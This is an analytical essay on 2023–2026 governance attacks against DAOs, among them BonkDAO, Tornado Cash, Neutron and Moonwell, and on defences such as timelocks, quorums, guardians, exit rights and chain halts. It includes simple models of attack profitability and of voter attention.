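BonkDAO cannot have taken a snapshot when voting opened, because tokens bought several days later still counted. As at Beanstalk, members therefore got little warning from the tally. The proposal had almost no support for most of the six days, so a member who found it absurd could reasonably have expected it to fail. Opponents of the disputed grant at Compound faced a similar problem, because most of the votes for it arrived in the last 34 minutes.

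Rekt's *BonkDAO* counts seven voting accounts out of about 18,000 members. QuillAudits gives a turnout of 2.9%, but the votes it lists add up to only 1.0% of the supply, and nearly all were the attacker's. Those who voted no held about 0.0008% of the supply. They would have needed more than a thousand times as many tokens to win, and they had little time to gather them after the attacker voted.

A public voting period can therefore pass without anyone organising a defence, even when the theft is written into the proposal. Members had no duty to read it, and each could assume somebody else had. BonkDAO's first public statement came about eight hours after the vote closed, according to Rekt. In an otherwise similar case earlier in 2026, monitoring software alerted the developers of another project, Reserve, and Reserve's members defeated the proposal within a day, according to *The Bonk DAO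 Governance Drain* (2026) by Hypernative, which makes the software.

### What the BonkDAO votes cost

QuillAudits estimates that the attacker's tokens cost $4.4 million. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO*, drawing on the tracing firm Chainalysis, reports that the attacker bought $8 million worth and borrowed the rest. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the vote, in which the attacker used a fifth as many tokens as the treasury lost. The lost tokens were worth about $20 million, so the voting tokens were worth about $4 million.

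QuillAudits recommends setting a quorum that costs more to buy than the treasury is worth. For BonkDAO this would have meant a quorum of just over 5% of the token supply, since the attacker took about 5% of the supply. But the purchase price of a quorum overstates the attacker's costs, because voting doesn't use up the tokens. Hypernative reports that the attacker withdrew them after the vote, and The Defiant reports that the same wallet began selling $5.3 million worth of BONK about an hour later. The attacker's costs were the interest, the trading fees and any fall in the price before the sale. BONK fell by more than 9% after the news, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). A 9% fall on $4.4 million is about $400,000.

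A 5% quorum would still have made the attack harder. The attacker would have had to obtain over $20 million in tokens without driving up the price or attracting attention, and would have lost more if the price fell. The quorum would also have made it harder to pass ordinary proposals, since only a handful of accounts voted even when the whole treasury was at stake.

Some people in the cryptocurrency business were reluctant to call this theft. Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, quotes Phil Fogel, co-founder of the risk firm Cork Protocol, who described it as a hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value. That description would fit DigixDAO, whose tokens were worth less in total than its treasury, but it doesn't fit BonkDAO. If 1% of BONK cost $4.4 million, all of it was worth roughly $440 million, over twenty times what the attacker took. BonkDAO's rules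 let holders of 1% of the tokens give away the treasury without the agreement of the other 99%.

Patrick Quinn, a lawyer who specialises in blockchain cases, told Castro that corporate law would "almost certainly invalidate" a vote that a shareholder used to take a company's funds. A controlling shareholder who did this might be liable for self-dealing. But for that rule to apply to BonkDAO, the injured members would have to show that the attacker owed the DAO a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in its interests. Quinn thought this might be difficult unless the DAO had adopted something like a company's structure. Claims for fraud, theft or unjust enrichment might be easier, but the members would still need a defendant, and nobody has confirmed who the attacker was.

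### Indexed Finance's threat to lock the treasury

Interest in Indexed Finance declined after a hack in 2021, but its timelock program still held various tokens under the DAO's control. Members mobilised and narrowly defeated an attack on 16 November 2023, but they expected another and doubted that they could win a second vote.

They therefore proposed to transfer control of the treasury to a program that nobody controlled, which would have put the tokens permanently out of reach. The next day, 22 November, a different account proposed to seize the treasury. This attacker had bought more tokens than the first, and the members could not raise enough votes to stop the attack.

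Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the members' own proposal saved them. It was a day ahead of the attacker's in the queue, and the attacker could not vote it down because they had bought their tokens after its snapshot. If both proposals took effect, the members' would lock the treasury first, leaving nothing for the attacker to control.

Neither side wanted that, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions. The attacker withdrew the proposal and received about $10,000 through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed. The DAO then handed control of the treasury to a wallet that requires several signatures and is run by former contributors to the project.

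The delay helped here because the members used it before the second attacker arrived. Had they started a day later, the attacker's proposal would have been first in the queue, and the members' threat to lock the treasury would have been empty. But the defence worked only because the members were prepared to lose everything, and it ended with them paying the person who had tried to rob them. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck in the first attack and to an unorthodox proposal in the second.

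The same method would be much less useful to a DAO that holds its users' savings. Members of Indexed Finance threatened to destroy a treasury left over from a declining project. If Term's depositors had threatened to lock their vault forever, most of the money at risk would have been their own.

### The code that Tornado Cash approved

In the other attacks, members could have learned what a proposal would do by reading its code. At Tornado Cash, the service that obscures where money came from, the code changed after members had reviewed it.

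A DAO proposal can refer to a separate program that contains its instructions. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a modified copy of an earlier proposal's program and claimed in the description that the logic was identical. According to the security firm Neodyme, the copy included a hidden provision that allowed the attacker to replace the code. The attacker did so after the vote, much as someone at the sailing club might swap a contract in the secretary's drawer after the members had voted to sign it.

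The attacker used the takeover to create more than a million fake votes, according to Fortune (2023), and so gained control of the DAO's later decisions too. By 26 May the attacker had sold about 470,000 of the DAO's tokens for ether. They later handed control back to the members.

More time to vote would not have solved this problem, because members would have spent it studying the wrong code. Cai and colleagues looked for a different kind of deceptive proposal, in which the description and the code disagree from the start. A voter can catch that mismatch by checking the code, but at Tornado Cash voters would also have had to ask whether the code could change.

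A careful reader could have found the added provision before the vote, since it was part of the copy. But the attacker discouraged members from looking by telling them they had approved the same code before. The attacker at Term did much the same by reusing the curator's standard text. Members with little review capacity save time by skimming whatever looks routine, so a harmful proposal that copies a routine one can easily go unnoticed.

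A voting program can prevent a substitution by recording a digital fingerprint of the code when voting opens and executing only code that matches it. Members would then be voting on the code that takes effect, but they would still have to read it.

### Are these attacks becoming more common?

The captures continued into the autumn of 2026. The table compares BonkDAO and Term with two later cases reported by White and EconoTimes: Neutron, the blockchain whose operators were winding it down, and Hifi Finance, a lending project.

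| Target, 2026 | Attacker's outlay | Sum at risk | Time to object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO, July | About $4.4 million, mostly recoverable | About $20 million | 6 days | About $20 million taken |
| Term Finance, August | About $1,000 | About $12 million in vaults | 6 days for the ether vault, 2 for the others | About $8.5 million taken |
| Neutron, September | $20,200 | $9.5 million | Unknown | $1.8 million taken before operators halted the chain |
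| Hifi Finance, October | Unknown | At least $1 million | Unknown; the deciding votes came at the last minute | About $1 million taken |

Neutron's users kept most of their money because the blockchain's operators could pause it, and did so shortly after the attack. The operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, then paused theirs for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million Cosmos Hub tokens from the attacker's wallet to one that a group of companies controlled. This was drastic because everyone else who used Cosmos Hub had to wait too.

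The Hifi account comes from a single blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, who says the attacker won control of the DAO and then created 25 million governance tokens. About $1 million of users' collateral left the protocol afterwards. If Spreek is right, the new tokens gave the attacker enough voting power to make any later vote by the members largely pointless.

Counts of such attacks vary with the definition. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* reports that the data service DefiLlama had classified five governance attacks in 2026 before Term, with losses of about $25.1 million. Blockaid counted seven captured projects in two months of the same period. The 28 incidents from 2016 to 2024 that Feichtinger and colleagues gathered include failed attempts and probable accidents, so they aren't directly comparable with either count.

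Some of the apparent increase must come from better reporting. Security companies now publish a reconstruction within hours or days. Several also sell tools for detecting hostile proposals, which gives them a reason to publicise small cases that might once have gone unnoticed. Attacks on cryptocurrency projects in general are also getting a lot of attention. Harrison (2026), in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, calls the current number of security incidents unprecedented. Sandmark's *BonkDAO Says $20mn of BONK Drained in Governance Attack* reports that the security firm CertiK counted 344 incidents in the first half of 2026, with losses of more than $1.31 billion. Captures by vote account for a small part of that.

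Better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. Thefts of several million dollars from a public ledger were already hard to miss in 2023, and researchers then recorded much smaller ones, such as the $230,000 taken from Synthetify. DefiLlama lists five attacks, and Term, Neutron and Hifi bring the total to at least eight in ten months. The earlier survey found 28 in about eight years, even with its broader definition. Attacks have therefore probably become more frequent, although recounting earlier years under the same definition would give a firmer answer.

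The amount stolen has not clearly risen. The same eight attacks in 2026 cost about $36 million, more than half of it from BonkDAO, while the Beanstalk attacker alone made $76 million in 2022. Many recent targets were small or neglected. In March 2026, for instance, someone bought roughly $1,800 of tokens at the lending service Moonwell and used them to back a proposal that put $1.08 million at risk, according to The Block.

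Sentora, an investment firm that monitors such votes to protect its own holdings, expects more of these attacks for two reasons. Governance tokens of small and mid-sized projects have lost more value than the treasuries they control. General-purpose AI models can also search public code, documents and voting records for DAOs with few voters, weak rules and enough money to be worth attacking. The first reason fits the prices paid in 2026. The second is plausible because all the information Term's attacker needed was public, but no published account of these attacks describes an AI agent choosing the target or carrying out the plan.

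## How long must a delay be, and what does it cost?

A six-day vote did not save BonkDAO's treasury. In August 2026, another DAO kept its $1.2 million after Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, noticed a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect and helped to stop it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

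The outcome depends on what people manage to do during the delay. A delay of T days can protect an institution only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < T

Even then, the people who respond must be able to block the decision, and the decision must not be able to shorten the delay. BonkDAO's opponents had too few votes, and Term's attacker set the timelock to zero.

In a DAO, a long timelock can't make up for a snapshot taken too early. The timelock starts after voting ends, when members can only withdraw their money or ask a guardian, if there is one, to cancel the proposal.

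### How likely is it that nobody looks?

The time to notice depends on how much attention members pay. The arithmetic below is a simple illustration and comes from no published study; its rates are assumptions. Suppose that somebody inspects a given proposal r times a day on average, at random moments. The chance that nobody inspects it in T days is then

e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. With one inspection every two days (r = 0.5) and a delay of seven days, the chance is about 3%.

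Suppose an attacker files twenty proposals, one of them harmful, and members divide the same attention equally among them. Each proposal gets one inspection every 40 days, and the chance that nobody inspects the harmful one within a week rises to about 84%. Members would need a delay of 140 days to bring that chance back to 3%.

Members also need time to respond. If it takes them four days to rally enough votes, an inspection helps only in the first three days, and even a lone proposal has a 22% chance of getting past them.

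Persistence also helps the attacker. If each proposal has a 3% chance of going unseen, an attacker who files one a week has a better than even chance that at least one will go unseen within 23 weeks. The attacker at Build Finance needed only two attempts. A delay can remove the attacker's advantage in reaction time, but the attacker can still file more proposals than members can review, or keep filing until members miss one.

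### Does the attack still pay?

a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, published by an investment firm, proposes that a DAO is secure when an attack would lose money. The attacker's profit is the value of the attack, minus the cost of acquiring votes and the cost of using them. Adding the chance q that somebody blocks the attack gives

expected gain = (1 − q)V − C

where V is the prize and C is the attacker's total cost. At BonkDAO, V was about $20 million and the attacker's tokens cost about $4.4 million. Even an attacker who expected to lose that whole outlay would profit on average unless the chance of being blocked exceeded 78%.

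But the attacker could resell the tokens. If that cut the net cost to about $400,000, the DAO would have had to block more than 98% of such attacks. At Term, where the attacker put up about $1,000, the figure is 99.99%.

The two formulas can be combined to estimate how long a delay must be. If every inspection leads to a block, the attacker succeeds only when nobody looks, so the attack loses money on average when

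T > ln(V/C) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a $20 million treasury, again assuming one inspection every two days in total.

| Attacker's net cost | Delay needed with one proposal open | Delay needed with twenty open |
|---|---|---|
| $4.4 million | 3 days | 61 days |
| $400,000 | 8 days | 156 days |

The delay must also include any time members need to organise. Doubling the treasury adds only 1.4 days to the delay needed when one proposal is open, whereas halving the attention doubles the delay. A DAO with few readers therefore can't easily compensate by waiting longer.

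Waiting raises the attacker's costs only slightly. At an assumed interest rate of 10% a year, borrowing $4.4 million for an extra week costs about $8,400. An attacker who buys the tokens instead risks a fall in their price, and large purchases push the price up. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models this price increase as the attacker's main cost. A longer delay therefore deters an attacker mainly by making it more likely that someone notices the attack.

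*End-to-End Anticapture* (2025), by the governance-security firm blockful, describes a similar calculation. After studying more than 30 attacks, the firm made the cost of an attack one of its main measures of risk. It had found a large holder accumulating tokens in ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain accounts. The holder could have used them to propose draining a $150 million treasury. The firm's remedy was a committee that could cancel such a proposal.

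### How long do DAOs actually wait?

Feichtinger and colleagues recorded the settings of 26 DAOs on 31 March 2024. The table gives these settings in days, using their rate of about 7,000 Ethereum blocks a day. Not every DAO has a figure for every stage.

| Stage | DAOs with a figure | Shortest | Most common | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the snapshot | 22 | 1 block (about 12 seconds) | 1 block, in ten DAOs | About 3 days |
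| Voting period | 25 | Just under 2 days | About 2.5 days, in five DAOs | About 14 days |
| Timelock | 18 | None | 2 days, in twelve DAOs | 7 days |

The survey labels the timelocks as blocks, but they must be in seconds. Compound's figure is 172,800, which is two days in seconds and matches the two-day timelock in Compound's documentation. 172,800 blocks would take more than three weeks.

The delay before the snapshot is the weakest of the three. Ten DAOs wait a single block, and two more wait less than half an hour. One block is enough to exclude flash loans, but it leaves members no time to delegate idle tokens against a hostile proposal. At Gas DAO, which had no timelock or guardian, four holders each owned more tokens than all members together had delegated. Any of them could have delegated their own tokens, filed a proposal and been sure of a majority one block later.

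Radicle, a software project, had a one-block delay, a vote of about two and a half days and a two-day timelock. If someone checks for proposals once every two days on average, there is an 11% chance that nobody looks during that whole period. But Radicle had no guardian, so a member who found the proposal during the timelock could not have stopped it, and the chance that nobody looks before voting closes is about 30%.

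Hifi was better protected than most, with about nine days from proposal to execution. It still lost control in October 2026 after a last-minute ballot. EconoTimes reports that the ballot was linked to four transfers financed through Tornado Cash. If Hifi's settings had not changed since 2024, members had two days between the vote and execution, and no guardian to call on.

Feichtinger and colleagues point out that a long timelock also forces an attacker to hold enough votes for longer to meet the proposal threshold. This helps only if somebody is ready to cancel the proposal when the attacker sells early, and nobody cancelled it at Indexed Finance.

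### Compound's nine-day repair

Delays slow repairs as well as attacks. When OpenZeppelin (2019) audited Compound's two-day timelock, it noted that users would gain time to leave if the administrators turned malicious, but that honest administrators would have to wait too.

Compound rewards people who use its lending service with COMP, its governance token. On 29 September 2021 it carried out Proposal 62, which let members set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. The new code had a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said nobody could switch off the payments and any change required a seven-day process, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

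At first the loss seemed limited to the 280,000 COMP in the faulty program, worth about $80 million. The rest of the reward money sat in a separate reserve, but anyone could call a function that moved accumulated rewards from the reserve into the program. Nobody had called it for about two months, and developers hoped to finish the repair before anyone did, according to a statement from Leshner quoted by CoinGape. Four days after the bug went live, somebody called the function and released another 202,472.5 COMP. Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* put the new total at about $160 million.

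Members filed a stopgap proposal within hours of discovering the bug. It passed, but its author cancelled it because it would have broken other services that collected COMP automatically for their users. A different repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug went live. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported that users had returned 163,000 COMP by mid-October and that about 200,000 were still missing.

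The extra release accounted for about two-fifths of the COMP at risk, and an emergency stop in the first four days would have made it harmless. The wait neither caused nor prevented the rest of the problem. Proposal 62 had gone through the same process, several members had reviewed it, and it passed by 729,781 votes to none. Inspections protect an institution only if the inspector recognises the harm, and in this case a few more days would probably have made little difference.

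Tally, which makes voting software for DAOs, asked in its newsletter whether such delays were worth the risk. It suggested that shorter delays might make sense while a few large holders dominated most votes, since a hostile takeover was then less likely. It also suggested a fast track with a shorter wait and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk's emergency route was such a fast track, and an attacker exploited it six months after the newsletter.

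The lending service Moonwell had a similar problem in early 2026. A faulty setting priced the token cbETH at just over a dollar when it was worth about $2,200, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Trading bots quickly began seizing borrowers' collateral at the false price. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that a risk firm, Anthias Labs, noticed within four minutes and cut the limit on new cbETH loans almost to zero. But correcting the price required a five-day vote and timelock, and the seizures continued.

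At Moonwell, noticing the problem and deciding how to respond took minutes, and the procedure caused almost all of the delay. Anthias could at least limit new loans because it already had that power. Many institutions similarly let someone stop things quickly but keep the slow procedure for everything else.

### A quorum that nobody could reach

Raising the quorum makes attacks more expensive, but most DAOs would often miss the 5% quorum that BonkDAO would have needed. In the 2024 survey, average turnout was below 5% of supply in 20 of the 26 DAOs. Even Uniswap averaged 4.96%, not far above its 4% quorum.

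Abracadabra, a DeFi project that once held more than $6 billion, set its quorum at 3 billion votes when only about 1 billion of its governance tokens, called SPELL, existed, so no vote could meet it. In September 2026 its managers proposed to close the project and pay holders of its dollar-pegged currency four cents on the dollar. The proposal drew just over 100 million votes and failed.

*Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) describes the second attempt. In October the managers submitted the same proposal with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth about $26,000. Two accounts voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, having bought nearly all of those tokens, mostly with money from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The other 296 million votes came from that same wallet. The managers treated the proposal as passed, although the voting website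 still showed it as rejected because the former team members who could change its settings were unreachable.

The managers were right that the old quorum made every decision impossible, and a separate vote to change it would have failed too. But they let a proposal set the quorum for its own approval, and a quorum set that way offers no protection. One critic had already called the first attempt "treasury looting".

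Abracadabra could have avoided the deadlock by setting its quorum as a percentage of the tokens in existence. It could also have barred the treasury from voting. The October proposal would then have fallen about 200 million votes short of even the reduced quorum.

### Limiting what members have to read

Since attention matters so much, an institution may do better to limit the number of proposals than to lengthen the delay. The usual method is a proposal threshold, which at Compound is 25,000 COMP in delegated votes. Anyone without that much support can lock 100 COMP to publish a draft, which becomes a formal proposal only if other holders delegate 25,000 COMP to it. Members can therefore ignore a draft until it has attracted serious support.

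A minimum token holding for making proposals deters attackers only if those tokens are expensive enough. BonkDAO's minimum was 100 million BONK, according to Rekt, or about $500 at the price the attacker paid. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in 17 of their 26 DAOs, anyone could have bought enough tokens on Uniswap alone to make a proposal. Uniswap did not have enough tokens for a buyer to outvote all the delegated tokens in any of the 26. The survey did not count tokens on exchanges run by companies, where the BonkDAO attacker bought most of the tokens.

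Thresholds also do little to limit the number of proposals, because the same tokens can support one proposal after another. With a forfeitable bond, the proposer pays a deposit on each proposal and loses it if members judge that proposal abusive. If Synthetify had required a $5,000 bond, the attacker would have risked $100,000 on the 20 decoy proposals to steal $230,000, though the same bond would hardly have mattered at BonkDAO.

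But somebody has to read a proposal before judging it abusive, and nobody at Synthetify was reading the proposals. The DAO could instead keep the deposit whenever a proposal fails to win a minimum amount of support, but Synthetify's attacker had enough tokens to pass the decoys. This rule would also punish honest members for unpopular ideas, and a large bond would exclude members who couldn't afford it.

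A limit on open proposals protects attention more directly. If a DAO allows only three at a time and members inspect one every two days, the chance that nobody looks at a given proposal in a week is 31%, compared with 84% when there are twenty. With three open proposals and a three-week delay, the chance falls back to 3%. The limit has to cover the whole institution, since limits per account are easy to evade. But an attacker could then fill all three places and keep everyone else out, including members trying to file a defensive proposal or an urgent repair.

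Some DAOs are experimenting with scheduled votes, for instance once a month, so that members know when to pay attention. Feichtinger and colleagues list this as a defence against spam. It would suit the sailing club if the club also limited how many motions each member could submit, because members could then read a month's motions in one evening. But if Compound had voted only once a month, it might have had to wait several weeks to stop the overpayments.

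## Who can stop a harmful decision, and what if they are captured too?

A delay gives people time to object, but somebody must also have the power to stop the decision. Radicle had a timelock but no guardian, and Term's depositors had a veto that almost none of them had registered to use. Some DAOs give a small committee the power to block decisions. Others give it to the people whose money is at stake, or let each member leave with a share of the treasury. If these all fail, the operators of the blockchain can sometimes halt it.

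### A committee that can only cancel

ENS, the naming service whose treasury blockful had worried about, set up a guardian to protect the funds. The treasury was growing while members delegated a shrinking share of the tokens, so a voting majority was becoming cheap compared with what an attacker could steal with it. In its proposal for the guardian, ENS estimated that an attack could return up to three times its cost, as in December 2023.

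The ENS voting program could already cancel proposals, but a cancellation had to go through the same process as a malicious proposal, so an attacker with a majority would have controlled both. As a stopgap, ENS delegated 3.8 million tokens to a program that can only vote against proposals. That made a majority more expensive, but an attack would still have been profitable. ENS then created a security council of eight people, any four of whom can cancel an approved proposal during the two-day timelock. The council can't spend money or change rules, so an attacker who captured it could only cancel approved proposals.

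If the council could veto its own abolition, the obstruction could last forever. ENS therefore lets anyone revoke the veto power after two years by calling a function, without a vote.

Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, gives its guardian much more power. In an emergency, nine of the twelve elected members of its Security Council can change the network's programs immediately. The council intervened in the recovery effort after an attack on the DeFi project Kelp. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, by the law firm Travers Smith, calls this step surprising. The ENS council could not do anything similar, because cancelling proposals doesn't help once a thief has the money.

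### A veto for the people whose money is at stake

Lido pools people's ether, earns rewards by using it to help run Ethereum, and gives depositors a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, make Lido's decisions and could in principle vote to harm depositors. Since 2025, a system called dual governance has let depositors resist by locking their stETH in a program.

If depositors lock less than 1% of all stETH, decisions take effect after the usual wait of a few days. Above 1%, the wait grows with the percentage locked, s:

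wait in days = 5 + 40 × (s − 1) / 9

The delay is five days if objectors lock 1% of stETH, 25 days at 5.5% and 45 days at 10%. If more than 10% is still locked after 45 days, Lido begins what it calls a rage quit, and LDO holders can't carry out any decision until the program has converted the objectors' stETH back into ether.

In this design, the length of the delay depends on the size of the opposition, so members don't have to guess the right length in advance. Depositors can also join the opposition after reading the proposal, whereas Term's snapshot excluded everyone who had not prepared beforehand. But they still have to notice the proposal. Lido holds millions of ether, so 1% is a lot for small depositors to assemble within a few days, and the veto depends heavily on a few large holders paying attention. A large holder could also use the veto to delay an urgent repair, and would get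 the locked tokens back afterwards.

### Leaving with a share of the treasury

MolochDAO, founded in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, lets members protect themselves individually. A member can destroy their shares at any time and take the corresponding fraction of the treasury. Each seven-day vote is followed by a seven-day grace period, in which anyone who did not vote yes can leave before the DAO spends the money. If a majority voted to pay itself the treasury and everyone else left in time, the majority would receive only its own share.

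If every other member of the sailing club had withdrawn an equal share of the £60,000 repair fund, the newcomer and his eleven friends would have been left with about £3,400. But members who were away in August would still have lost their money, and the club would have had no repair fund whichever way the vote went.

The right to leave can also attract people who want to break up the institution. Nouns is a DAO that auctions one cartoon character a day, each a token with one vote, and puts the proceeds in a treasury. In 2023 it added a rule that let holders of at least 20% of the tokens hand them in and move their share of the treasury to a new DAO. Other holders would then have seven days to join them. That September, holders of more than half the tokens left with about $27 million. Many had objected to how Nouns spent its money, but others were traders who, like those at DigixDAO, had bought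 tokens because each sold for less than its share of the treasury.

### Moonwell's emergency switch

Moonwell, the lending service that took days to correct a false price in February 2026, faced a hostile vote the following month. The vote targeted its operation on the Moonriver blockchain, where holders of a token called MFAM govern the service. On 24 March someone spent $1,808 on 40.17 million MFAM, just over the 40 million needed for a quorum, according to CryptoRank's *Moonwell fights hostile takeover governance vote*.

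DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808 to hold an entire crypto project* gives the price before the purchase as $0.000025 per token, so the attacker paid about 80% more than that on average. Large purchases push up the price, which is supposed to deter attackers, but here the increase cost only about $800.

The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reports that an attacker took 11 minutes to buy the tokens, file a proposal and vote it past the quorum. The proposal, titled "Protocol Recovery – Admin Migration", would have transferred control of seven lending markets, holding about $1.08 million of users' money, to a program the attacker had written. That program already contained the transactions needed to empty the markets. An ordinary script can carry out such an attack, and the accounts of this one don't mention an AI agent.

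Moonwell's members could try to outvote the attacker. By 26 March, about two-thirds of the votes were against the proposal, and one member who had not yet voted was thought to hold at least 48.8 million votes, enough alone to outweigh the attacker's known tokens. But a snapshot had fixed everyone's voting power, so opponents could not buy more. blockful warned that the attacker might have other wallets that already held tokens at the snapshot, and could vote with them in the last block of voting.

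blockful preferred the other defence, the Break Glass Guardian, which is a wallet shared by three parties. Any two of them could return control of the markets to the DAO, even if the proposal passed. Moonwell had paired this guardian with a second role, the Governance Return Guardian, so that the two had to work together to reassign control.

How the attack ended is unclear. Voting was due to close on 27 March, and a 24-hour timelock prevented the attacker from taking the money before the 28th. The reports from The Block, DL News and CryptoRank cover events only up to the 26th, so they don't show whether the members' votes or the guardian stopped it. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* later listed "a $1 million governance attack in March" among Moonwell's exploits. That figure matches the amount at risk, but it doesn't show that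 anyone lost the money.

### Halting a blockchain to stop a thief

A guardian offers no protection if the vote it is meant to check can remove it. The guardian was no use for this reason in the attack at Neutron in September 2026. Astroport and Drop, two applications on Neutron's blockchain, held the $9.5 million at risk. Their guardian was a wallet requiring several signatures, which protected their settings. Antipov (2026) explains in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* that a vote of the whole network outranked this wallet. The attacker's proposal contained 11 commands that could replace the applications' administrators.

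The proposal, titled "AIATO: AI Agent Takeover", looked like an experiment in letting AI govern a blockchain, but Antipov does not report that any AI agent took part. About an hour before voting closed, the attacker uploaded code with a function for withdrawing everything. About 11 minutes before the close, they bought 31.62 million tokens for $20,199 and staked them to get votes. All the staked tokens protecting the network were worth only about $113,000.

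ChainCatcher (2026) reported in March that Neutron, as part of winding down, would replace its own governance system with the standard one for the Cosmos family of blockchains. The standard system counts the stakes held when voting closes, so members could not see the attacker's votes until the last few minutes. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026) adds that the proposal was expedited, which gave it a shorter voting period. The active part of the attack took about 24 minutes.

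Validators, the operators who add new blocks to a blockchain, responded to the attack. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, reports that pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million. Some of the stolen assets had already reached Cosmos Hub, so its validators stopped that blockchain too, for nearly 25 hours. When they restarted it, they moved the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's own token, to a wallet that several validators controlled.

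White reports that 1.73 million ATOM was moved, but Antipov gives 1,227,121 and Toon about 1.2 million, worth $2.2 million. The lower figure fits the other sums better, because $2.2 million plus the $5 million trapped on Neutron and the $1.8 million that reached Ethereum is about $9 million, close to the total at risk.

The halts prevented the attacker from keeping about four-fifths of the money. They worked because the attacker had to move the money through blockchains whose validators could agree quickly to stop. Nobody halted Ethereum for the remaining $1.8 million. The validators interrupted everyone else's use of Cosmos Hub and took tokens out of an account without its owner's signature. They did so to return stolen property, but the same power would be dangerous if the validators were captured.

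### The split of Steem

This had already happened at Steem, a blockchain that ran a social network. Steem's token holders elected 20 main operators, called witnesses. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the network. Steemit owned about a fifth of the tokens and had promised not to vote with them. The witnesses feared that Sun would, so they changed their software to freeze those tokens.

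On 2 March, Sun's side replaced all 20 witnesses with the help of three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which voted with tokens their customers had deposited. Tokens used for voting on Steem took 13 weeks to withdraw in full, so the exchanges had tied up their customers' money. Binance said it had thought the request was for a routine upgrade, and it withdrew its votes within days. Other members then voted some of the old witnesses back in, but neither side had enough seats to control the network.

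On 20 March, Sun's opponents launched a new blockchain, Hive. They copied Steem's record of who owned what, but gave no new tokens to Steemit or to a list of accounts that had supported Sun's witnesses. Other holders kept their old tokens and received the same number of new ones, so they could choose either blockchain without giving up their savings. Sun kept Steem, but most of the community he had bought it for left.

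The people who stayed in control of Steem still had power over its accounts. In May 2020 Steem's new witnesses changed the software to seize more than 23 million tokens, worth about $5 million, from accounts that mostly belonged to opponents of the takeover. Technically, this was much like what the Cosmos Hub validators did six years later.

Steem had a way out because anyone can copy a blockchain's records and software. Splitting works less well when an institution has property that can't be copied with its records. If half the sailing club left to found a new one, they could copy the membership list but not the boathouse. Copying a blockchain that records claims on dollars in a bank has the same problem, since the bank will honour only one set of claims.

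The episode is also hard to judge. Sun had bought the tokens legally, and the witnesses froze them before he had used them to vote, so his supporters could argue that the witnesses, not Sun, had captured Steem. His opponents could reply that Steemit had acquired the tokens on the understanding that it would never use them to control the network.

### When a guardian has to judge politics

A guardian at Compound would have faced the same difficulty in July 2024, when Humpy's allies won their grant of 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, with about 52% of the vote. They described the grant as an investment that would earn a return in a vault they managed. Opponents saw it as an attempt to take the money and the voting power that came with it.

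Compound's timelock gave people two days after the vote before the proposal could take effect. A guardian that cancelled it would have overruled a majority in a vote that followed every rule, but doing nothing would have given one group lasting influence over Compound. Compound's other large participants instead negotiated with Humpy's side, which gave up the grant within days in return for plans to pay part of Compound's reserves to people who locked up Compound's token.

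The settlement gave the losing side most of what it wanted, but it also rewarded the people many members considered attackers. It worked partly because Humpy was a known figure who held many Compound tokens and would have lost money if their price had collapsed. An anonymous attacker with borrowed votes has little reason to bargain unless members can threaten to destroy the assets the attacker wants, as they did at Indexed Finance.

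Compound's members later voted on another allocation of tokens. An anonymous delegate told DL News that the result was a "bulwark against DAO capture" by large holders like Humpy, but Humpy had cast the most votes in favour. A guardian that judged proposals by who supported them would have struggled to judge this one.

A DAO can make the guardian's task easier by telling it to block thefts but not policy decisions. That rule would settle cases like Term, where the proposal sent depositors' money to a stranger, but not the Compound case, because the two sides disagreed about whether the grant was a theft.

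### Drift's captured council

In April 2026 an attacker used a guardian's powers to rob Drift, a DeFi project on the Solana blockchain. According to a Drift statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), the attacker carried out "a rapid takeover of Drift's Security Council administrative powers" and stole about $280 million. This loss was nearly eight times the combined loss from the eight captured votes counted earlier for 2026.

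According to the statement, the attack involved durable nonces. An ordinary Solana transaction expires within a couple of minutes if nobody submits it, but a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it. This is useful when signers live in different time zones. An attacker can also store a signature obtained by deception and use it much later, when the signer has forgotten about it. Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people at Drift, though Bloomberg Law presents this as speculation.

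The Drift attack was closer to a break-in than a capture, since Drift calls the access unauthorised and does not mention a vote. But it is strong evidence against giving a small committee broad powers. Four or five people are easier to study, deceive, bribe or threaten than thousands of token holders, and a council with administrative powers can do anything a thief would want. If Drift's council had only been able to cancel proposals, taking it over would not have given the attacker the money.

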